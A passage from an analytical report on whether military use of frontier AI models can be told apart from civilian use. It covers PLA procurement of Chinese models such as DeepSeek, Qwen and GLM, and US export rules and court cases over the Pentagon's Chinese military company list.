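Fielding a model takes longer than retraining it because the military also has to test it, connect it to existing defense systems and train staff. A weapon needs suitable hardware too. Hickey counts all of this as part of the cost of conversion. But for desk work such as intelligence analysis, the model is most of the system, and a capable general model may need little or no fine-tuning, so a rival could not count on much warning before it was put to military use.

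Some of Hickey's assumptions from July 2024 no longer hold. Hickey assumed that every company producing frontier models was American and saw this as a partial guardrail against military misuse, though it may never have reassured Beijing much. Chinese developers are now only months behind the leading American laboratories and make the best open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer's usage policy, which sets out what the model may be used for, is very hard to enforce.

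Hickey also judged that military integration of foundation models was very limited, and that the ratio of military to civilian gains was therefore low. The ratio has presumably risen since then, given the reported use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran, but nobody seems to have measured it.

A military that uses a frontier model through a data center needs much the same processors as the model's commercial customers. This weakens a third assumption, that militaries would mostly run AI on older, sturdier chips, which would have helped outsiders identify military use. The assumption may still hold for AI inside missiles. On each of these points, civilian and military uses are now harder to tell apart than they seemed in 2024.

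### Does military AI still look military?

A skeptic could argue that armed forces don't use an AI model on its own. They build it into missiles, drones and command posts, adapt it with classified data that no civilian customer has, and run it on closed networks in guarded buildings. Outsiders can see at least some of this. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Badman and Rajan, 2025) treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a distinct subset of autonomous weapons, which makes sense only if somebody can identify them. On this view, Vaynman and Volpe were wrong to treat a whole family of technologies as a single thing.

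Finished weapons are usually easy to recognize. A cruise missile is identifiable whatever software guides it. Small drones are harder to classify, and Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone from 2006 onward, as cheap commercial machines spread. But recognizing a weapon isn't enough to determine which AI model it contains. Hickey thinks inspectors would have difficulty confirming this even with access to the equipment, because its operators can so easily change the software. A developer who calls its model civilian is claiming that no military system uses it, and a rival can't verify that claim by identifying and counting weapons.

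A contract to supply a particular model to a classified network would be strong evidence of military use. But classified networks are designed to hide what runs on them, so a rival who finds no link to a developer learns fairly little, especially if the model's weights are public, since a military could then run it without a contract. Such links can expose a false claim of civilian use, but their absence does much less to help an honest developer prove a true one.

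Data centers are also hard to classify as civilian or military. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places frontier computing between missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to identify, and biotechnology, where one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Outsiders can find a cluster of thousands of advanced chips because it is a big industrial installation, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programs at the same time.

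Daley argues that even to check the size of a training run, a monitor might want to know how the chips connect, how busy they are and what the workload is. The same records could show how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites support national-security work. Better analytical tools might not help, because a monitor could use them to extract more secrets from the same data, giving the inspected country reason to share less. This supports Vaynman and Volpe's worry about disclosure, even where the hardware is in plain sight.

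The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University, calls military AI "comparatively invisible" and "extremely dual-use". It analyzed 128 arms-control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. This figure is imperfect evidence of a detection problem, because weapons can lack oversight for other reasons. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors and didn't need them, because foreign intelligence services could recognize a warship under construction.

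In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe still put AI in the dead zone, but suggest that leading states and companies could agree on standards, such as separate hardware for military systems, that would make its military uses recognizable. Such standards would hardly be needed if secure networks and special equipment already made those uses recognizable. The proposal does support the skeptic's point that distinguishability can change, as it did with rockets.

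The skeptic's argument therefore narrows the forecast but does not overturn it. Large weapons that carry AI probably belong in the same category as warships and aircraft, which outsiders can recognize even when they cannot safely go aboard. General models that analyze intelligence, plan operations or write software remain in the dead zone, and companies most often describe these models as civilian.

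## What is known of the Chinese military's use of commercial AI

Outsiders can rarely tell which armed forces use a general-purpose model by studying the model itself. Most of what researchers know about the PLA and commercial AI therefore comes from procurement notices, contract award announcements, and papers by military researchers. These documents show fairly clearly that the PLA wants commercial AI and that many firms outside the state sector sell to it. They show much less about any one frontier developer, because the PLA can often use a company's model without dealing with the company.

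### Who wins the contracts

The most detailed public study of the PLA's AI suppliers is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The study identified the relevant notices with Chinese keywords and an OpenAI language model, and a human reviewer decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

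Of the 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers used company websites and business registrations to look up the 338 that had won two or more. Of these, 243 (72%) declared no state ownership. These 243 firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of the firms were founded after 2010, and most are small.

State-owned firms still lead by other measures. Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties, and one state electronics group, CETC, won 90 contracts. The average award to a state firm was about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for a firm without declared state ownership. Among awards with a listed price, state firms received about 63% of the money that went to the 338 organizations, and firms without declared state ownership received about 26%.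 All the priced awards in the study came to $535.5 million over two years, a modest sum compared with the several hundred billion dollars China's military spends each year.

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion is responsible for the 243 firms' sales to the military. Chinese technology companies multiplied over the same period for ordinary commercial reasons, and some would probably have sold to the military without any encouragement. The study covers only two years, both long after fusion became a national strategy, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

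The study found that 72% of repeat suppliers declared no state ownership. It would be a more serious misreading to conclude that a private Chinese AI firm has a 72% chance of working for the PLA. That chance depends on the share of private firms that are suppliers. The estimate that about 2% of private high-technology firms did defense work in 2019 is a measure of that share, and it is compatible with the 72% figure. A rival forming an initial estimate about an unfamiliar Chinese developer needs to know the share of private firms that are suppliers, and nobody seems to have a recent figure for it.

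The study's "AI-related" label is broad, covering drones, virtual-reality trainers, logistics systems and data collection as well as language models. McFaul and colleagues profile suppliers including iFlytek Digital, which makes speech and translation systems, the satellite-software company PIESAT, and the drone maker JOUAV. They do not profile DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot, the four developers whose models come up most often in American complaints.

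A firm that declares no state ownership is not necessarily private or civilian. The speech company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives ultimately benefited from the new ownership. A former fighter aircraft designer founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and the company took large investments from two provincial-level governments and sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone. CSET counts Tengden among the firms without state ownership because the company does not report any.

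East China Normal University won five of the contracts, including one for software to help unmanned platforms navigate, although an Australian tracker of Chinese universities' defense links rated it "low risk". A foreign government that classified Chinese institutions as military or civilian by reputation would have wrongly counted the university as civilian, at least for that project.

### What the PLA asks for

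Award notices give little detail about what the PLA is buying, but requests for proposals give more. A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests into English, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese text of the ones they analyzed.

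The PLA asked for software to pick out submarines from underwater sound, follow ships by combining data from many sensors, generate and detect deepfakes, and map how opinions spread through online networks. In separate requests, it asked for a language model that could gather information from across the internet to help influence chosen targets and another that could spot early signs of an epidemic.

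Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They read many of the requests as trial purchases by a military that wants to find out quickly what works and doesn't expect every project to succeed. A request is therefore weak evidence that the PLA obtained a working system, and the researchers say they cannot tell how much of this technology the PLA has adopted.

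Some of the PLA's requests, such as those for forecasts of tides and fog or models of normal sea traffic, would look ordinary if a shipping company had published them. The researchers reasonably assumed that these maritime projects had a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, already appears in these requests, which end in December 2024. Many of the notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, but DeepSeek was founded only in 2023. Probasco and colleagues take its appearance as a sign that the rule was not universal. An older company could also have bid with a product that used DeepSeek's model, possibly without DeepSeek's knowledge.

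### Four ways a model can reach a military

A military can obtain a commercial model by contracting with the developer, buying a reseller's product that includes the model, downloading open weights, or working directly with the developer's staff to use or adapt it. These routes can overlap, but they have very different implications for a developer's claim to be civilian.

A signed contract is a structural tie that the developer knows about. Direct cooperation damages a civilian-use claim at least as much and is harder to detect, since it may involve no purchase and therefore no procurement notice. A developer may earn nothing from a resale or a download, and may never learn that either happened.

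A military can use a commercial model without any tie to its developer, as happened with Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. The paper was good evidence that people in the PLA were using Llama, but it provided no evidence that Meta was working with them.

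Keeping a model closed does not entirely prevent the Chinese military from making use of it. Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (republished by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). This technique, called distillation, gives the researchers a smaller, specialized model that they can run on their own machines. It is not evidence that OpenAI supplies the PLA.

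Military use of Alibaba's Qwen does not show that Alibaba has ties to the PLA, any more than military use of Llama shows that Meta does. Beijing's legal power over Alibaba is a separate concern, and it is equally serious whether or not the PLA downloads Qwen.

A developer can truthfully say that it does not work with the PLA even if PLA staff use its model every day. But that use would make it false to say that the model is used only for civilian purposes, a broader claim that developers of open-weight models can hardly ever justify.

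### The House committees' records

The most specific public evidence on the leading Chinese models comes from a joint report that two committees of the US House of Representatives published on November 20, 2026. Military use was not its main subject. The committees mostly wanted to know why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were building Chinese open-weight models into their services. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the findings drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The committees also examined PLA purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in some detail:

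| Date of notice | What the PLA sought | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run on a military office network and adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Comments on a plan to develop software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax |
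| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 10, 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where staff practice attacks on computer systems | DeepSeek |

These records are good evidence of what parts of the PLA wanted. The July 10 notice called for the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so the intended use was clearly military. The medical notice suggests that the PLA may also want AI for non-combat work, since armed forces also have hospitals and a great deal of office work.

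The records do not show whether the PLA bought anything, or from whom. The May document asked only for comments. The January notice was for servers, so a hardware company could have filled the order without involving Alibaba or DeepSeek. According to IANS, the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Several of the notices require the models to run locally or on an isolated network. This suggests the use of downloaded weights rather than a subscription, because a developer's online service would not work without an internet connection. The developer could still be more closely involved, since the PLA might hire its engineers to install and adapt the model. But the PLA would not need them for a basic installation, which many Chinese companies could do.

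A notice that names Qwen should barely change a rival's opinion of Alibaba, because the PLA has good reason to want a free, capable and easily customized model anyway. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Like Airbnb, a PLA office can use Qwen without a contract with its developer.

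The committees' report contains another example of a model being used without a tie between its developer and the user. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two chairmen describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen reasonably treat this as a warning about the models' capabilities, but it does not imply that DeepSeek knew the attacker.

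### The evidence on each developer

There is some evidence of direct contact between the PLA and Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models. The committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company but, as IANS notes, did not say in their report what the visitors discussed.

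The visits may have had an innocent or less serious purpose, such as requesting a demonstration or assessing a security risk. The officers would have had reason to be interested. The House Homeland Security Committee report cites an American developer's finding, published in September, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Still, a cyber-espionage unit would not need to visit repeatedly just to download a model. The visits deserve more weight than any of the purchasing notices, though they are far from showing that Zhipu adapted a model for the PLA.

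Seyfferth's *Bloomberg* (2026), a German-language summary of that news agency's reporting, states that four of Zhipu's founders worked on an AI research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This is evidence of an older tie between the founders and a funder, on the intelligence side rather than the military side, and it does not establish what Zhipu does now.

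The October 2024 notice for GLM adds little, since Zhipu had already published open weights for some of its models. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, and accused it of helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It said this well before the committees reported the visits, so it was not responding to them.

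DeepSeek's models appear in more of the PLA notices than any other developer's, but the notices mostly point to downloading or resale. The allegation of direct cooperation comes from an unnamed senior US official, who told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official also counted more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and related organizations. Reuters could not verify these claims, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions. Even if the count was accurate, it covered mentions rather than contracts. DeepSeek's models were free and well known by then, so many mentions would be unsurprising whether or not the company was helping.

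Alibaba is also accused of cooperating directly with the PLA. The accusation rests on the White House memo that the company called "completely false" in November 2025. The purchasing records published since then do not settle the dispute. They show that PLA offices wanted to run Qwen, which is compatible with Alibaba's denial, and they contain nothing about the memo's allegation that the company provided technical support for operations against American targets.

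Of the four developers, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has the least evidence linking it to the PLA. The May 2026 request for comments lists Kimi as one of four model families that had to run on an isolated network. The US government has also accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, but that is a commercial and security complaint unrelated to the PLA.

None of the records IANS describes is a signed contract between the PLA and any of these four companies, and its article includes no reply from them. Their silence may have little to do with guilt. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of congressional advisers in July, and that observers saw this as part of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. If Beijing discourages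 all its companies from answering such questions, we can infer almost nothing from these four companies' silence.

The House Homeland Security Committee report also states that leading Chinese developers depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. This dependence gives the government influence over them, but it does not by itself show a tie to the PLA.

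### Gaps in the record

All of these studies rely on what the PLA chose to publish, which excludes classified contracts, so the totals are almost certainly too low. McFaul and colleagues also lack a set of notices from early 2023, and they point out that winning a public tender can lead to later work by invitation only. A frontier developer with a sensitive military contract is just the kind of supplier that would be missing from the published records. The absence of a published contract with Alibaba or DeepSeek should therefore make a rival only slightly less suspicious.

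The published notices are probably not a random sample either. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA writes such explicit requests partly to attract commercial vendors that have never worked with it. The PLA has traditionally bought major weapons from state firms, usually without competition. If so, public notices exaggerate the share of private firms among the PLA's suppliers while understating the total number.

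Outsiders also have trouble checking the researchers' work. The requests in the second CSET study are no longer online, and the study omits citations to individual notices because the notices are sensitive, though it invites readers to get in touch with questions. The House report has a classified annex. Anyone outside the committees who wants to judge the claim about the visits to Zhipu has to decide how far to trust the people who made it.

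Those people have interests of their own. The chairmen of both committees are Republicans who want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), whose title suggests little doubt about the conclusion. The American developer that tested Zhipu's model is presumably a competitor. Part of the material on distillation came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

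None of this makes the evidence false. The PLA wrote the purchasing notices itself and had no obvious reason to invent an interest in DeepSeek. The sources' interests matter more in what they choose to publish. A congressional committee looking for military links has little reason to list the Chinese developers for which it found none, so its report cannot show how common such links are. CSET's studies are easier to trust on this point because they state their search terms and limits, and McFaul and colleagues warn against blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities.

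Small Chinese companies can also mislead by exaggerating their military business, since registered military suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation at home. Beijing Magicode, for example, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations. CSET did find three contracts for the company, but a researcher who relied on such advertising alone would probably count too many military suppliers among small firms and too few among large developers with foreign customers, which have good reason to keep quiet about such work.

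## How US law treats Chinese companies' claims to be civilian

Public records rarely settle whether a Chinese developer works with the PLA, but American officials still have to decide which Chinese firms may buy US technology and which may sell to the US government. The rules they apply depend mostly on a company's ties to the Chinese state and seldom require proof of military use. A company's statement that its products are civilian counts for very little. Courts have not changed that, but in several cases they have made the Pentagon produce better evidence or explain its decisions.

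### Export rules on civilian buyers

Until June 29, 2020, an exception called Civil End Users let American companies ship certain goods controlled for national-security reasons to civilian customers in China, for civilian purposes, without applying for a license. The Commerce Department abolished the exception on the grounds that China and other countries of concern were integrating civilian and military technology development, so exporters could no longer easily tell whether a customer's purpose was civilian. The department did not have to show that any particular customer had lied. In effect, it discounted all such customers' claims and gave decisions about these exports to government licensing officers.

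A stricter military end-user rule took effect on the same day. The United States already required licenses for some exports to China meant for military purposes. The revised rule also covered sales to military users for any purpose and applied to a longer list of goods, many of them fairly ordinary. A private company can be a "military end user" if its work is intended to support military uses. Its promise to use a particular shipment in its civilian business does not remove the license requirement.

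Civilian-use claims still matter in export licensing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of some advanced AI chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Among other conditions, it required assurances that the chips would not go to military uses. An application without such an assurance should fail, but officials can also refuse one that includes it. This is sensible because nearly every buyer would be willing to give the assurance.

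### Who counts as a "Chinese military company"

Export rules limit what Chinese firms can buy, while the Pentagon's 1260H list mainly affects what they can sell and how American customers see them. The list, which Congress created in a defense law for 2021, publicly names "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Originally, a company qualified if it belonged to, answered to or acted for the PLA or another body under China's Central Military Commission, or if it was a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base".

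The law gave eight grounds for calling a company a military-civil fusion contributor, and any one of them was enough. They included knowingly receiving state assistance through science and technology programs started by China's military industrial planners, being affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, having premises in a military-civil fusion zone, holding a military production license, and advertising on a military procurement platform. Under a catch-all ground, the Secretary of Defense could also add any other company they considered appropriate.

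In December 2024 Congress widened the definition of a "Chinese military company". A company now qualifies if it is "affiliated with" the PLA, the police, the industry ministry or SASAC, the agency that supervises China's state-owned enterprises. Affiliation means "close formal or informal association". Congress also specified that state assistance includes being named a "Single Champion" or a "Little Giant", titles the Chinese government gives to leading or promising specialist manufacturers. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, said in a court filing that thousands of companies are Little Giants, including sellers of clothing, watches and cotton textiles.

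None of these criteria depends on what a company says its products are for. The product itself matters only because of the phrase "to the Chinese defense industrial base", which judges have had to interpret. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Hesai argued that only companies supplying the Chinese government or military for defense purposes contribute to that base, while the Pentagon argued that any dual-use product was enough. The judge thought Hesai's reading was too narrow for a law about military-civil fusion, and the Pentagon's was too broad because virtually every product can have some military use.

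The judge adopted the standard of "substantial military application". A company can meet it even if the PLA neither buys nor uses its product. A frontier AI model would probably meet it easily, given how many uses the PLA has sought for such models in its purchasing notices.

The limit may also matter less now, because it applies only to companies listed as military-civil fusion contributors. Since the 2024 amendments, the Pentagon can list a company for a close association with the industry ministry or SASAC without finding that it contributes to the defense industry. A developer could therefore be listed as a "Chinese military company" even if it proved that its model had no military value.

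The Pentagon cannot sign or renew contracts with a listed company after June 30, 2026. The Department of Homeland Security has a similar restriction, and the Department of Energy cannot give listed companies certain grants and loans. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) predicted that the direct contracting ban might have little immediate effect, given the kinds of companies on the list, few of which were likely to be selling to the Pentagon. Listing does not stop private American companies from buying a firm's products.

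Being labeled on the list can harm a company more than the ban does. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Congress designed the list partly to "name and shame" companies. WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue from American customers. Within weeks of its listing, some of those customers had canceled contracts or moved work to competitors, and at least one supplier had suspended shipments.

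### The June 2026 list

The Pentagon published its latest list on June 10, 2026, with Alibaba and the search and AI company Baidu among the additions. It contains 188 companies, according to 肖 (2026), in *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*, a Chinese business report on the lawsuits. The 2024 amendments also require the Pentagon to publish a justification for each listing. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) shows how brief these can be:

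| Company | Main business | The Pentagon's published grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing, AI models | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with the industry ministry |
| Baidu | Internet search, AI models | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with the industry ministry |
| SenseTime | AI software | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with the industry ministry |
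| Tencent | Social media, games, AI models | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| Unitree | Robots | Indirect ownership by and affiliation with SASAC; Little Giant title |
| JA Solar | Solar panels | Little Giant and Single Champion titles |

The entries for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime are identical apart from the company names, and the entry for NIO, which makes electric cars, is almost the same. The published grounds for listing Alibaba concern its links to two civilian arms of the Chinese government. Its entry does not mention Qwen or the allegations in the White House memo, so the listing does not confirm the memo. The Pentagon may have classified evidence, so the published grounds may not be its only ones.

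Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. This may be partly because the law covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, so their absence is poor evidence that the Pentagon considers them civilian.

Alibaba sued within two weeks. It argued that its business is commercial and unconnected to China's military, and that the Pentagon had labeled it without evidence (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). China's foreign ministry also objected, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies.

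The first argument may not help Alibaba much, since a purely commercial company can still have a close association with a ministry. Its complaint about evidence is more promising. The published entry does not explain how Alibaba is associated with the industry ministry, and courts have already rejected some of the Pentagon's attempts to prove such an association.

### From a technology award to a military label

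The Pentagon first listed DJI, which makes consumer and commercial drones, in October 2022. The company asked to be removed, was listed again, and sued. Its case shows most clearly how a company can meet part of the 1260H test through a series of inferences, none involving a sale to the PLA. Judge Bradley Garcia set out the reasoning for the federal appeals court in Washington in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026).

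The Pentagon started with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Because the agency also does planning for the country's defense mobilization body and has links to the Central Military Commission, the Pentagon treated it as part of the "military industrial planning apparatus". DJI did not dispute the description. In December 2020, the agency recognized DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a title held by 1,636 companies.

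The Pentagon then cited an article about the benefits of that title from a business-finance platform in Shenzhen, where DJI is based. According to the article, a company with the title receives tax breaks, support from state funds, and cash subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan (about $700,000 to $2 million). The Pentagon concluded that DJI was receiving these benefits, and was therefore "knowingly receiving assistance" through an effort begun by military planners.

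DJI argued that being eligible for benefits did not show that it had received them. The article did not mention any specific payment to DJI under the program. The appeals court nevertheless upheld the finding on August 14, 2026. Garcia pointed out that the article described centers as enjoying benefits, rather than merely being eligible for them. One benefit was a lower tax rate on imported equipment, which most companies would use if they could. DJI had also sought and received many other government subsidies.

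These are reasonable grounds for thinking that DJI probably received some assistance. The court was deciding only whether a reasonable official could conclude from the evidence that it had, not whether it actually had, and that standard is easy to meet. DJI's lawyers said it had never received any assistance through the title. Garcia dismissed this as a "self-serving assertion by counsel" that could not outweigh the Pentagon's evidence.

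The award itself is the weaker part of the evidence that DJI works for the PLA. DJI told the trial court that other holders included makers of cars, dishwashers and sausages. If civilian companies are about as likely to hold the title as military-linked ones, holding it should barely change a rival's estimate of whether a company works for the military. The trial judge answered that the law did not require the assistance to have a military purpose, as long as military planners had begun the program. This may be a fair reading of the law, but a company can then be found to meet the assistance test on evidence that shows almost nothing about military use.

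DJI also argued that the Pentagon had ignored Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said held the same title. The appeals court said the Pentagon had never considered those companies and did not have to investigate every similar firm before listing one. The list is therefore also a poor guide to unlisted companies.

The Pentagon still needed to find that DJI contributed to the defense industrial base. Both sides agreed that this was a separate requirement, so the appeals court assumed it was. The Pentagon's report had a section on the subject, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The trial judge had upheld the finding without looking at the classified version, based on other evidence, mainly that drones are useful in war.

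Garcia rejected this approach. Under a long-standing rule of US administrative law, judges must assess an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave, and cannot supply better ones. The appeals court could not tell whether the blacked-out reasons had anything to do with the evidence the trial judge relied on. It sent the question back to the trial court, which may now read the classified reasons and decide how much of them, if any, DJI or its lawyers can see.

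DJI is still on the list while the case continues, and it may win if the Pentagon's secret reasons are weak. But the ruling does not prevent the Pentagon from relying on evidence the public cannot examine.

### DJI's ban on combat use

DJI said that it neither designed drones for armed forces nor sold to them. It also prohibited the use of its drones in combat and suspended sales to business partners in Russia and Ukraine to keep its products out of the war. These restrictions resemble the usage policies that AI developers publish, and the trial court had an opportunity to decide how much weight such a policy should carry.

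In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether DJI's drone technology had a substantial military application. "Whether or not DJI's policies prohibit military use is irrelevant," the judge wrote. Both sides in Ukraine had modified DJI drones to carry small explosives, so the technology clearly had such an application. The Pentagon did not need to show that DJI had wanted its drones used this way or had marketed them to soldiers.

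The legal question was whether DJI's drones were useful to armed forces, and the judge was not accusing the company of insincerity. Its policy against military use was evidence of what it intended, and perhaps of how hard it had tried to prevent that use. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could ban military use, enforce the ban as well as it could, and still contribute to the defense industrial base if its model was good at planning operations or finding software vulnerabilities.

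It is now unclear whether courts will follow this reasoning. The appeals court overturned the trial judge's finding of contribution because it rested on reasons the Pentagon had not publicly given. The appeals court did not discuss the combat ban or decide whether "substantial military application" is the right test. Another judge could still give a usage policy some weight, but nothing in the appeals court's opinion suggests that one would.

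### When courts reject the Pentagon's evidence

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against DJI but rejected much of the Pentagon's case. The Pentagon had argued that DJI was affiliated with China's industry ministry because a DJI employee had worked on one of the ministry's projects and the company had helped draft a safety standard for civilian drones. The court found this too little to prove a close association. If the Pentagon has only similar evidence about Alibaba or Baidu, a court could also reject its finding that they are affiliated with the ministry.

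The Pentagon had also wrongly placed DJI in a military-civil fusion zone. It confused two zones in the city of Xi'an and treated a DJI building in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away, as if it were in Xi'an. It also claimed state ownership without knowing the size of the state investor's stake. These mistakes did not help DJI at trial, because one valid ground for calling it a military-civil fusion contributor was enough.

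WuXi AppTec did better in August 2026 because all three of the Pentagon's grounds appeared to be wrong. The most important was that a state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, a conclusion the judge called "flat-out wrong". In the sources, 5.32% was the share of the fund made up of WuXi stock. WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It put the fund's real holding at about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

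The other two grounds came from a table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon read it as evidence that WuXi had partnered on research with a PLA hospital and with universities under a Chinese defense agency. The table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as outside laboratories. The European drug company Novo Nordisk was the applicant for the study at the PLA hospital, and the University of Michigan was the applicant for another study at a hospital linked to one of the universities. The judge observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

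On August 7 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continues. The court also questioned whether "indirect affiliation" is a ground for listing, since the word "indirectly" in the law seems to apply only to ownership and control, but it did not need to decide this. The question could matter a great deal to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, because the Pentagon describes all three as "indirectly affiliated" with a state or military body.

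An earlier version of the law produced a similar result for Xiaomi, best known for its phones. In 2021 a judge found that the Pentagon had probably been wrong to call it a "Communist Chinese military company". The Pentagon had relied partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder, which more than 500 entrepreneurs had received, including the leaders of an infant-formula company and a chili-sauce maker. The judge thought such an award proved very little. That reasoning is sound, but it offers companies less protection now that Congress has written two broad business awards into the definition.

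Hesai has maintained that its sensors are only for civilian use and that it has no connection with the military, according to 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026). On August 18, an appeals court held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it again. The court did not decide whether Hesai's claims were true.

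The Pentagon had warned that companies could use advance notice to hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new firms. This is a real risk in some cases, but Hesai was publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. Garcia saw no specific reason to think that notice would have made concealment more likely. The court left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

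DJI had lost a similar argument four days earlier, largely because its lawyers claimed that the label had shut the company out of its trade. That was hard to believe because DJI still led the world market. Hesai instead relied on its automatic loss of the right to compete for government contracts. A company that makes Hesai's argument should now have a good chance of seeing the unclassified evidence in advance.

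That chance to reply could make a company's denials more useful. DJI had written to the Pentagon twice to explain that a state-owned investor no longer held its shares. The Pentagon gave the letters little weight because they were unsworn, and the trial judge accepted this. DJI later produced a sworn declaration, but the judge could not rely on it because it was not in the record behind the Pentagon's decision. A company that sees the evidence beforehand can submit sworn ownership records or contracts in time, which would help it disprove a tie but would not make its intentions relevant.

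Alibaba's case has so far mostly concerned the penalties that accompany listing. One rule bars the Pentagon from contracting with any company whose lobbyists also represent a listed firm, and all of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company when the rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). A judge granted Alibaba temporary relief in July. Baptista and Chen's *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026) reports that it won a preliminary injunction on October 26. The order protects other companies from losing Pentagon contracts and appears to concern the lobbying rule rather than the listing itself, so it should not be read as a finding that Alibaba is civilian.

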